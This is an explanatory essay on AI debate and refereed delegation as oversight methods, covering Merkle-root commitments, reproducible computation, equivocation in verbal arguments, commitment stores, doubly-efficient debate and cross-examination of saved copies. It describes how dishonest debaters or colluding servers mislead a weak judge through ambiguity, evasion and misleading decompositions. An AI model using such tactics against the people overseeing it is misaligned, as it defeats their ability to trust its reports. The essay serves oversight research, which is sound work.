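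The referee could refuse to let one party's defeat count against others who gave the same answer. It would then have to treat those parties as a team whose members may disagree about the intermediate states, and settle those disagreements too. In the worst case, colluding members could force the honest party to produce an access log for every step of the program. The referee could instead require each party to put down a deposit, which it would lose if defeated. Nehab and Teixeira object that the deposit would have to grow with the value at stake, which would exclude everyone but the wealthy.

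In their own solution, each party commits at the start to a computation hash, the Merkle root of a tree with one state hash for every step. Parties that send the same computation hash form a team. If the saboteur commits to the true trace, it joins the honest server's team, but it cannot then report 64 at step 4, because no Merkle proof connects 64 to the team's root. If it commits to a trace that contains 64, it joins a different team, and its defeat does not affect the honest server's team. Any member may reply for a team, since the referee checks every reply against the root. A team with one honest member can lose only if that member fails to reply in time.

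In a match, the referee moves down both teams' trees together. At each level, it asks each team for the two hashes beneath the current one and checks that they combine to produce the current hash. If the teams' left-hand hashes differ, the referee goes left, and otherwise it goes right. The path ends at the first step where the traces differ, and the referee checks that step with an access log.

This protection requires every party to compute a state hash after each instruction, even if no dispute follows. Hashing takes far longer than the instruction itself, and the resulting tree would have ten billion leaves for the energy-market program. Nehab and Teixeira therefore run the tournament in stages. At first the parties commit only to every 2²⁴th state, or about 611 states for that program. When a match has narrowed the dispute to the stretch between two of these states, all members of both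 teams commit to a finer series within it, and a team splits if its members now disagree. The spacing falls to 2¹⁴ steps, then to 2⁷, and finally to one. Even here, the parties fix most of their trace on request, but before each stage's search begins, they fix every state the referee may ask about in that stage.

In a test on the energy-market program, one honest party beat 300 dishonest ones. Computing the first-stage hashes raised the time for a run from 109 to 250 seconds on one processor core, or to 163 seconds with eight cores. The tournament took 128 minutes with all 301 parties sharing one 48-core computer. Nehab and Teixeira estimate it would take 72 minutes if each party had its own core.

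Payment schemes can also call for a whole-trace commitment. *Outsourcing Computation* assumes that both servers act to maximise their profit, and the client pays both if their reports match. If the reports contained only a yes or a no, a server that skipped the computation could guess and be right half the time. Each report therefore includes the Merkle root of the whole table of states, which a server cannot guess. The servers could still agree on an invented root, so the scheme offers a prize to a server that breaks such an agreement and reports the correct one. The prize is more than twice the maximum cost of doing the work honestly.

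### Making honest machines agree exactly

Rounding in neural-network programs can leave honest servers with slightly different states. If two states differ in even the last digit of one number, their hashes look unrelated. Two honest servers training the same network could therefore disagree at the first checkpoint, and in a tournament they could end up on different teams. Before the servers can commit to a trace, someone has to fix a rule that determines every bit of it.

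Verde's library, RepOps, does this by controlling the order of additions. When a computer multiplies two matrices, each number in the result is a sum of products. RepOps lets the processor compute many of these sums at once, since their order does not matter, but it always adds the products within each sum in the same order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, and uses random-number generators that produce the same sequence on every run.

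The fixed order leaves some of the processor's capacity unused. *Verde* measured the extra time against PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library:

| Model | Processor | Running the model | Training it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
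| Llama (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The overhead of around 60% for the small Llama model thus applies only to the A100. On the T4, a smaller processor, the model takes more than three times as long to run and almost five times as long to train. For large matrix multiplications, *Verde* gives an overhead below 30% in its introduction, but its benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. For small matrices, the overhead is around 200%.

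A client also has to pay at least two servers to do the same work. *Verde* puts the total at less than ten times the cost of the plain computation, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof from a single server. Such a proof takes about 15 minutes for one training step of a network with 125 million parameters.

*Verde* also discusses a method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that does not fix the order of operations. The computer runs each operation at a higher precision than the program needs, then rounds the result. One party records how it rounded the doubtful cases, and anyone who repeats the work follows the record. The method slowed the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 by only 20–40%, but it produced 18 megabytes of records per training step. It also works only if differences between machines stay within the extra digits, and there is no guarantee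 that they will.

RepOps has so far worked only with 32-bit numbers and a single graphics processor per server. Developers often use 16-bit numbers to save memory, and they increasingly split training across many processors. Each processor then holds part of a sum, so RepOps would also have to fix the order in which the processors combine their parts.

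## Why an argument in words does not bind the debater who makes it

A debater can hash a written argument just as a server hashes a machine's state, after which she cannot change a sentence without the judge noticing. But servers in a computation dispute also rely on three things that a debater arguing in words cannot count on: the program gives every state one correct successor, a machine can produce the whole trace with a reasonable amount of computation, and an honest server never has a reason to retract a state.

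### Choosing how to split a claim

A claim in an argument has no single correct set of subclaims, whereas two honest servers produce the same trace. Suppose the coding AI in the pull-request debate claims that a function returns the right value. It can go through the code line by line, cite a test, or show that the function behaves like an older one that engineers have used for years. Two honest debaters might choose different routes, and the judge would learn nothing from the difference. Bisection compares two parties' reports on the same step. Here there is no common step, so Bob has to assess each of Alice's subclaims on its merits.

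This freedom does not by itself let a dishonest debater win. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always has a false figure to attack, wherever Alice puts her extra prime. He would also have a false subclaim to attack in an argument in words if the subclaims did establish the claim and he could tell which of them was false. With primes, the judge adds two numbers to check that the subclaims establish the claim. In most arguments, the debaters can also dispute whether the subclaims establish the claim.

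Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. They argued about physics puzzles that they understood well and the judges did not, one for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. One puzzle has an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floating in water, and asks what happens to the water level when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount.) The team found that dishonest arguments often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. For the ice cube, such an argument could go like this:

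- Part of the bubble is below the waterline.
- When the ice melts, the air escapes.
- Water then fills the space that the air took up.
- So the water level falls.

The first three statements are true if the bubble sits low enough. The argument leaves out the ice above the waterline, which also melts and makes up the difference. Bob will not find a false subclaim.

Barnes and colleagues thought that debates went better when the honest debater built a case than when the honest debater could only attack an argument like this. They changed the rules so that both debaters present an argument at the same time and then object to each other's. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a further change, which adds to each round the question of which answer the subclaims favour, so that the honest debater can challenge the inference itself. This question serves the same purpose as the addition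 check in the prime-counting debate, but the debaters may have to argue about it, whereas a judge can do the addition directly.

Timing also matters more when the argument is in words. In the 8-step example, choosing midpoints late did not help the cheat because the referee could run the disputed step, but a judge has no step rule to run. If Alice hears the challenge before choosing her support, she can pick whichever support is hardest to refute, even if it doesn't fit with what she would have said elsewhere. Publishing all her subclaims in advance would remove this freedom, if she could write them all down.

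### What a hash leaves open

Suppose Alice argues that a town can safely keep its bridge open on fair days. Before the debate, she publishes the hash of a report that makes two claims:

1. The bridge is safe under normal load.
2. Fair-day traffic is a normal load.

The bridge can carry 40 tonnes. It carries up to 30 tonnes on weekdays and up to 60 on fair days, which fall every Saturday. The report does not define "normal".

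| Meaning of "normal load" | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A weekday load, up to 30 tonnes | True | False |
| Any load the bridge regularly carries, up to 60 tonnes | False | True |

No single meaning makes both claims true, so the report does not support its conclusion. But Bob can challenge only one claim. If he challenges the first, Alice says she meant weekday loads. If he challenges the second, she says she meant any regular load, and that the fair takes place every week. Either way, when the judge hashes the report, the result matches the hash Alice published, because she has not changed the text.

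Even in refereed delegation, the step rule fixes meaning, not the hash, and everyone has that rule before the dispute starts. Alice could define "normal load" in her report, and the hash would then bind her to that definition too, which would be enough for this dispute. But her definition would use other words, such as "load", which could mean the weight on the bridge at one moment or the weight that crosses in an hour. She cannot define every word that someone might later dispute.

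Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a debater claims X and claims that X implies the answer. X has a weak meaning that is true but does not imply the answer, and a strong meaning that implies the answer but is false. The debater uses the weak meaning to defend X and the strong meaning to defend the implication. They compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when criticized.

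This happened in their debates when one debater argued that as air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air or only the ice that remains. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and it does not. The debater switched meanings depending on which part the opponent attacked. "Displacement due to the iceberg" was also ambiguous, since it could refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" had two possible meanings as well, which differ slightly because air also holds the iceberg up a little.

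When a phrase has only two meanings, the opponent can ask which one the debater intends before choosing what to attack. Bob could ask Alice how many tonnes a normal load is. But the debaters may not be able to clear up every relevant phrase in the amount of text that the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues limited each argument to 250 characters. The honest debater could try to explain that the other side had used "the iceberg" in two ways, but the team found that this did not work reliably. They expected less familiar concepts to cause more trouble, since volume and displacement are fairly easy to understand. Their evidence comes from informal trials on a few puzzles, so it shows that using a phrase in two ways can work but not how often.

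The problem also has a formal version. A machine runs for 2^n steps, and its memory is larger than the whole debate transcript. Alice claims a false final state and describes the state halfway. In the first round, Bob can find the false half, because exactly one midpoint state follows from the true start and exactly one leads to Alice's false end. These two states differ in at least one bit, so Bob asks her for that bit and challenges the half that her answer makes false. In the next round, at least one end of the disputed stretch is a state that Alice has described but not fully specified. After a few rounds, this is true of both ends and the midpoint. A huge number of exact midpoints may then fit her account of each half, although none fits both. Bob cannot find out which half is wrong with any feasible number of questions.

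If a state has a million bits and the judge can read only a thousand bits describing it, each description fits 2^999,000 states on average. A vast number of states also share each state hash, and nobody can feasibly find two that do. But Alice can easily find a second meaning for "normal load".

### Evasion and honest ambiguity

In the team's first debates, which were free text, the dishonest debater often avoided making definite claims. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest side responded by asking what "density varying" meant and adding a question of its own. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections each side had answered. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

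Better reading skills would not necessarily have helped the judge. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists discuss a problem the listener does not understand at all. Each physicist says the other has made a mistake, and the listener cannot tell which accusation to pursue.

Barnes and colleagues tried formal styles of argument, asked debaters to commit to claims in advance, and made each round focus on one claim from the round before. These rules made it harder to avoid a question, but a debater who had committed to a specific claim could still choose how to interpret it. They later addressed this by questioning a saved copy of the debater that did not know which part of the argument was under attack.

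Barnes and colleagues rejected a simpler rule, that a debater who says something ambiguous loses, because honest debaters are inevitably ambiguous too. Ambiguity can arise even in arithmetic. In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of these are "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true only if the range includes 5. To reach a total of five, the debater must also claim that there are three primes up to 5, which is true only if that range includes 5 as well, so the argument counts 5 twice. An honest debater might also write "between 5 and 10" without thinking about the endpoints, so the judge cannot treat the phrase as a sign of cheating.

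Debaters may start from an unclear question, whereas servers in a computation dispute start from the same input. Barnes and colleagues found that a second answer to several of their puzzles could reasonably be defended, which they noticed only when they tried to construct dishonest arguments. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "question-definer", a person who tells the debaters what the question means without seeing the debate. This gives both sides the same starting point, but it does not settle what their later statements mean.

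### Arguments too long to write out

A Merkle root saves the referee from reading the whole trace, but whoever computes the root must still produce all of it. A server can do this because running the program produces the trace. But an argument that a human could check may be far too long for anyone to produce, even when the AI system reached its answer quickly.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) sets out this problem by treating a human judgement as a single step in a computation. One of its examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and someone must judge what counts as clear for each study. The post's question is how many such steps an argument needs for a person to be able to check every one.

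The extended Church-Turing thesis gives a general reason to expect that some human-checkable version exists. According to the thesis, a simple theoretical computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the AI system and the human judge both perform computations, the AI's steps should translate into steps the human can check, with at most a polynomial increase in their number. But a polynomial can grow extremely fast. In the post's example of n^100, two AI steps would become 2^100 human-checkable steps, or about 10^30, and ten would become 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

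The exponent of 100 is not a measurement, and the true increase may be much smaller. But repeated modest increases also multiply. Suppose the AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a human takes another 1,000. The full argument then has a million steps. If the explanations need two more rounds of explaining, with 1,000 new steps for each existing step, the total reaches 10^12.

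Barnes and Christiano explain how such a gap can arise with human experts, who can reason compactly using concepts that a layperson lacks. An expert may trust these concepts because they have worked in many earlier cases, and there may be no logical argument for them from simpler principles. Barnes and Christiano think there are many more questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident than questions on which the expert can, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies this confidence to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a similar example for AI. A language model may learn a quick rule of thumb from its training data, but a justification that people can check may be about as long as the data.

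Even simple questions can need long arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments for their physics puzzles as trees, with each claim supported by the claims below it. Some trees had around 30 claims when they were less than half complete.

Recursive debate deals with the length of a full argument by having Alice write out only the part that Bob challenges. In the example where each of 1,000 steps expands into 1,000 more, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But the argument's length is then also one reason she can choose the second thousand after she hears the challenge.

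Barnes told Filan that she had considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they would need and then letting them use only claims from that list. She concluded that this was "really intractable". The debate could go in too many directions, and an opponent would look for a question that the list did not cover. (For some arguments there is a further problem, which is that neither debater knows which claim is false.)

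A debater could also commit to the AI system's own computation. Refereed delegation can already do this, since *Verde* can settle a dispute over what a particular neural network outputs on a particular input. But its trace consists of matrix multiplications, which can prove that the network answered "the bridge is safe" but not that the bridge is safe. Records of the system's reasoning in words may not help much either. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that does not follow the reasoning behind its answer, because the judge does not share its intuitions. The debater can make mistakes when constructing that argument for the judge.

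### Why honest debaters need to revise

An honest server loses nothing by committing to its trace, because it will never need to change it, but an honest debater may be right about the answer and still have made a poor argument for it. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a debate about a puzzle involving three icebergs. The honest argument had more than 20 claims, although only one branch had reached a claim simple enough for the judge. The honest side would probably have lost if the debate had reached claim 9, because it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support that claim. Barnes and Christiano write that the honest side would have had to go back and restructure the part on gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

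If Alice had published the hash of this argument and the rules held her to it, Bob could have attacked claim 9 and won with the wrong answer. Under strict binding, Alice can therefore lose because of an honest mistake as well as a lie. The risk grows with the length of the argument because Alice has more chances to make a mistake, and Bob needs only one. If each of 100 claims had a 1% chance of containing an honest mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 63%.

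The 2020 rules allow limited revision. After both debaters have raised objections, each can accept an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or contest it and risk losing the whole debate over it. An honest debater can therefore correct a single claim. But the rules do not include a turn for rebuilding the rest of the argument around that correction, and the iceberg argument needed one. If they did, a dishonest debater could use that turn to change the argument whenever an opponent got close to the flaw.

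### What commitment stores record

Argumentation theorists faced the same dilemma long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogues in which each participant has a commitment store, a running record of the statements they are committed to. Douglas Walton asked in 1992 whether a commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a person says and does, and he associated the second view with Hamblin. The second view suits a judge, who can read only what a debater said.

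Hamblin's rules let participants withdraw statements. If a participant is committed to both a statement and its opposite, the other can require them to give up one. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that in one of Hamblin's systems both sides can go on withdrawing statements forever. But a discussion that banned withdrawals would also fail, because a dispute ends only when someone changes position. Drawing on *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which he wrote with Walton, Krabbe looks for rules that allow withdrawals but penalize them.

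The cost depends on the kind of commitment:

| Commitment | Must the speaker defend it? | Can the speaker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes | Yes, but connected reasons go with it |
| Free concession | No | Yes, in the more permissive discussions |
| Presumption | No | Yes, with a justification |
| Fixed concession | No | No, not within the same discussion |

In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter argues that the fine skating weather will last because, according to John, the almanac predicts it. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter stops relying on it and cites weather reports instead. Under Krabbe's rule, he also gives up his appeal to John's word, which is useless without the almanac. Likewise, if Alice withdrew her claim that fair-day traffic is a normal load, her first claim would no longer count as a reason for opening the bridge, and she would have to find a new argument.

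Walton and Krabbe also combine strict and lenient rules. The main discussion allows retraction, but if one person refuses to accept something that seems to follow from their own position, the other can demand a strict sub-discussion in which neither may take anything back. The loser must accept the point, and can withdraw it later only by also withdrawing at least one of the starting concessions that the winner used. Rules like these would let the honest side in the iceberg debate replace claim 9 without making Bob argue against claims that keep changing. Krabbe supports them with short invented dialogues between people who are trying seriously to convince each other. How well they would work against a debater trained to win is an open question.

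They do not fix the meaning of a statement. Macagno (2011), in *The Presumptions of Meaning*, explains that Hamblin relied on a "presumption of meaning-constancy": participants assume that a word keeps its meaning until someone who alleges a change gives evidence for it. In a debate with a weak judge, Bob must therefore explain the two meanings of "normal load" in the little space he has. The honest debaters in the iceberg puzzles had to give similar explanations, which did not work reliably.

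Macagno gives the example of the Obama administration's 2011 argument that its military operations in Libya did not need authorization from Congress because they were not "hostilities". The administration took that word to cover only operations with ground troops, sustained fighting and exchanges of fire. A commitment store would record the administration's statement accurately but would not settle the dispute over what "hostilities" means.

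Hamblin treated equivocation as a point of order, meaning that the participants settle how to use the word before they return to the subject. This requires rules for raising such points. In pragma-dialectics, another approach to argumentation, a speaker should withdraw an ambiguous contribution, but *Ambiguity in a Dialectical Perspective* notes that the procedure does not regulate how the other side raises the criticism. Van Laar's *Ambiguity in argument* proposes a formal system in Hamblin's style with rules for raising it. The system also lets the parties examine whether a complaint about ambiguity was appropriate, to discourage nitpicking and excessive precision. A debate would need similar protection, since a dishonest debater could otherwise use up the judge's time by asking for definitions.

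A commitment store also grows one statement at a time. Krabbe allows for unstated commitments, which others can infer from a person's background or behaviour, but these enter the record only when they come out in the discussion. Unlike a team's root in Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, Alice's store contains nothing about how she will answer a later challenge, so she can decide how to support claim 1 after Bob attacks it.

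## Binding a debater by a full written argument or a saved copy

Alice cannot choose her support after hearing the attack if she has to write out her whole argument first. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post proposed requiring this of both debaters. Each would write a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, and then read the other's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from their opponent's text. If Bob quoted a sentence and said it had no support, Alice would have to reply with the sentences that supported it.

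In the bridge dispute, Alice would have to give reasons for both claims in advance. For the first, she might cite a test in which the bridge carried 30 tonnes. For the second, she might say that the fair brings up to 60 tonnes across it every Saturday. Bob could quote both reasons, and the judge would see that they concern different loads. The reasons would clarify what Alice meant by her claims, whereas the hash of her two-claim report fixed only their wording.

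Barnes replied that the method works only when the debaters can write down the entire argument. She thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. The method falls short of the original hope for debate, that a short exchange could settle a claim even if the full argument for it was exponentially long.

### What a written argument can prove

Barnes described the difference in terms of complexity classes, saying that if the debaters have only polynomial time, full write-outs reach the class MA instead of PSPACE. A problem is in MA (short for Merlin-Arthur) if every "yes" answer has a written proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time using coin tosses. The check may err, but it must accept a good proof more than two-thirds of the time and, if the true answer is "no", accept any supposed proof less than a third of the time. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues,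 in *BPP Has Subexponential Time Simulations Unless EXPTIME Has Publishable Proofs*, call these "publishable proofs", which a reader can check without asking the author anything.

PSPACE also contains problems whose answers seem to need far longer proofs. For example, Alice might claim that the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 200 moves, with two choices at each move. A written proof would have to cover all 2^100 sequences of the opponent's 100 moves. In a debate, Alice plays for the first player and Bob for the second, so the judge sees only 200 moves. But Alice has to find the winning moves, which may take far more computing power than she has. Researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than MA, though nobody has proved it.

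### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) turned the full write-out into an exact protocol. Its motivating example is an AI system that drafts a contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read every draft in full would be too expensive. The paper models the task as a program of T steps that can request human judgements as it runs, such as whether a clause means what the client wants. Alice claims that the program outputs "yes", and Bob disputes it.

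1. Alice writes the transcript of the whole run, with one entry for each step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the entries that the program reads at that step.
3. The judge reads only those entries and the disputed one, and checks the step. If it calls for a human judgement, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's claim is true, she can write the true transcript, and Bob will have no wrong step to name. If her claim is false, at least one entry in her transcript must be wrong given the entries it depends on. Bob can run the program himself, find such an entry and name it. Truebit's search takes the same form when the Solver covers every state in the first round, except that the Solver posts hashes of the states instead of writing them out.

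Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a halving version, in which Alice gives only the program's state at the midpoint and Bob picks a half. Here l is the length of a question to a human and S is the size of the program's memory:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |

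In the judge's time for halving, the factor log T is the number of rounds, because the judge checks one state from each round. In the other times, it comes from keeping track of positions. For a million steps, both factors are about 20, since halving takes 20 rounds and identifying one of a million positions takes 20 bits. Suppose that a program runs for a million steps, has 100,000 bits of memory and asks questions of 1,000 bits. Leaving out constant factors, the honest debater needs about 20 million operations with halving or the full transcript. The judge needs about 2 million operations with halving, because there are no hashes and it has to check complete states, and about 20,000 with the full transcript.

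The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the honest debater and the judge, who both work within these limits. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. But the honest debater has to run the program, which means accurately predicting what people would say at every step that calls for a judgement. The paper leaves open whether rougher predictions would be enough. Its guarantee also covers only arguments that a person could check by reading the entire transcript, given enough time.

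*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read. Suppose the dispute is about the output of a circuit, a network of simple gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates and 43 for about a trillion.

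They also proved that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length, and Alice then writes out the calculation by which the judge would decide who won. Bob points to an error in that calculation, and the judge checks only that place. This result does not contradict Barnes, who said that full write-outs reach only MA, because Alice does not write out the whole argument here. The debaters in this model also have unlimited computing power, whereas Barnes was describing debaters with polynomial time.

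### Steps on which people disagree

People often disagree about a step, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The 2024 paper treats a human judgement as random, because the answer depends on which person is picked to give it. This brings back a problem that Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018, that Alice could choose the random outcomes to suit herself.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, the debaters choose each outcome jointly. Suppose Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a flaw in a certain study. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1 through a copy that cannot see the other side's number. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 sum to 1.3, which leaves 0.3. Because this is below 3/4, the transcript records a flaw. The result is random if at least one side picks its number at random, so neither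 side can steer it. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then puts the question to people. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins.

The honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this probability. The number of human judgements grows with K², where K measures how much small errors in the individual probabilities can change the final answer. K is low for an average over many people's answers. It is high if the program instead checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, because a single wrong answer flips the result.

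When K is constant, the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. But with K = 1 and the constants in the paper, the judge would need about 20 million human judgements to settle one step, too many for anyone to use the protocol as printed. This figure is weak evidence about the best possible protocol, because the theorem is about growth and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

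Alice can also propose the plan herself. A researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice would then write a plan, justify it and execute it, and Bob could object to any step of the justification or the execution. This extends the guarantee to MA problems in which the checker may ask for human judgements, so it covers the kind of problem Barnes named in her reply.

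### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues had a remedy for arguments that nobody has written out. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment. The opponent can question the copy later. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot tell which part of the argument is under attack. They called this cross-examination. (The 2024 and 2026 papers also use the word for a full transcript of which the judge reads only a part.)

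Under their rules, a question and its answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time on it only if a debater quotes it. Saving a copy of a language model is easy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one can query the same model with the later messages removed.

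Suppose the system saves a copy of Alice just after she publishes her report on the bridge, which can carry 40 tonnes. Bob asks the copy, "What is the largest normal load, in tonnes?"

| The copy's answers | What Bob does |
|---|---|
| Always 30 | Challenges claim 2, since fair-day traffic reaches 60 tonnes |
| Always 60 | Challenges claim 1, since the bridge can carry only 40 |
| Sometimes 30 and sometimes 60 | Shows the judge both answers |
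| No clear figure | Rephrases the question, then shows the judge the refusal |

If Alice settles on a meaning from the start, Bob knows which claim is false. If she leaves it open, her copies will contradict each other or what she says later. For example, if a copy answers 30 with probability 0.7 and 60 otherwise, asking ten times will produce both answers about 97% of the time.

Bob could also have asked Alice directly before choosing a claim to attack, but in a long debate he may not realize which phrase matters until several rounds later, when she knows what he is after. With saved copies, he can go back and question a copy of Alice from before she knew.

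Barnes and colleagues show such an exchange for the claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks what "between" means in terms of less than, greater than and equal to. The reply is that the number must be greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 qualifies, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes. If the reply had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the argument counted 5 twice.

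A copy may also avoid giving a definite answer. If Bob asks whether it agrees with a claim and it answers that the claim is badly framed, Alice should not be able to rely on that claim later, because Bob can quote the answer. Barnes and colleagues thought that if a dishonest strategy broke cross-examination, it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

### Why separate copies act like a table of answers

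If Bob asks Alice two questions in a row, her second answer can depend on the first. If he puts each question to a fresh copy from the same moment, each answer can depend only on its own question. One could then list every possible question next to its answer. The saved copy fixes this table even though nobody has written it down. (If the copy answers partly at random, the table contains probabilities, and Bob can repeat a question to expose the variation.)

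The lone prover could pass the spot checks by moving its error after seeing which steps the verifier asked about. Separate copies cannot do this, because a copy asked for the number after step 7 does not know whether another copy is being asked for the number after step 8. Together, their answers form a trace from 3 to 17, which must contain a wrong step.

A Merkle root can also fix such a table, but somebody has to compute every entry first. Saved copies can fix a table that is too long for anyone to write. For example, a map might have 2^100 countries, with a short program that determines whether any two are neighbours. Alice claims that she can colour the map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Her full colouring would have 2^100 entries. Bob names two neighbours. If the judge asked one copy of Alice for both colours, it could just name two different ones, so the judge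 asks one copy about the first country and another about the second.

If three colours are not enough, every table gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. With unlimited computing power, Bob can find and name that pair. If three colours are enough, Alice can have a correct colouring in mind, and no pair that Bob names will expose an error.

This is a problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and colleagues argued that saved copies extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which sorts several proposals for training AI systems by complexity class, gives the same two classes for debate without and with cross-examination. Debate without copies cannot go beyond PSPACE because a computer can work out who should win by trying every possible move in turn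 and backtracking, which requires little more memory than a single transcript.

Barnes and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the program with 2^n steps whose states are too large to describe in the debate. If a copy of Alice saved at the start has a definite answer for every bit of every state, those answers form a table, and Bob can find a wrong step in it and steer the debate there. If Alice then keeps to the table, the judge will see that the step is wrong. If she changes a bit to make the step correct, Bob asks the saved copy for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

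### One prover and several provers

Complexity theorists found the same gap in protocols with no opposing debater. A polynomial-time verifier that can toss coins and question one prover of unlimited power can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the verifier can decide exactly the problems in NEXP if it questions two or more such provers who cannot communicate during the questioning.

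NEXP is also the upper limit for provers questioned separately. Each prover's strategy is a table with exponentially many entries that gives its answer to each sequence of questions it could have received. To decide whether the provers can convince the verifier, a computer could guess all the tables and then run the verifier on every possible sequence of coin tosses. This takes exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP.

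| What the judge or verifier relies on | Computing power of those who argue | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One written proof | Polynomial, once they have the proof | MA |
| One prover, questioned over many rounds | Unlimited | PSPACE |
| Two opposed debaters with a single transcript | Unlimited | PSPACE |
| Several provers, questioned separately | Unlimited | NEXP |
| Two opposed debaters with saved copies | Unlimited | NEXP |

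The methods differ because Bob names the bad pair in the map debate, while a verifier without him does not know where to look. In a map with 2^100 countries and a single bad pair, random questions would almost never reach that pair. Babai and colleagues therefore had the provers encode their table in an algebraic form that the verifier could test with random questions.

This difference matters when steps depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem about a single prover and PSPACE fails if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person whose answers follow no known formula, but opposed debaters still help. The judge in the map debate could ask a person whether the two countries are neighbours, and the rest of the argument would stay the same. Single provers may still be useful here, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents efficient single-prover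 protocols for computations that consult a black box.

Reaching NEXP requires a Bob who can search 2^100 countries. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the same limit as when debaters write out their arguments in full. Saved copies therefore help real debaters mainly by fixing the meaning of ambiguous statements and sparing them from writing out every detail, but they do not make exponentially long arguments safe to trust.

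### Imitating saved copies with people

Researchers can't save a copy of a human debater, so they have to approximate one. Barnes and colleagues proposed backtracking. If Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way Bob did not expect, the debate returns to the round in which she made that statement. She confirms her answer, and the debate continues from there, with Bob free to attack a different claim. Once they reach the end without going back again, Bob has predicted every answer he needed, which has the same effect as Alice committing to those answers at the start. But a losing debater could keep sending the debate back forever, so both debaters have to act in good faith.

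They also described a game between teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their teammates are out of the room, and they write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has adapted an answer, he can challenge it. Alice's teammate then reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Bob's teammate reads the whole debate and both answers, and Bob's team wins if he correctly guesses which answer came from Alice's teammate.

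Barnes and colleagues had not tested this game when they described it, and readers soon found problems. One pointed out a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should challenge. Another suggested asking Alice and her teammate a yes-or-no question and letting Bob win if their answers differed. But the two could agree to always say "yes", and Bob could ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently.

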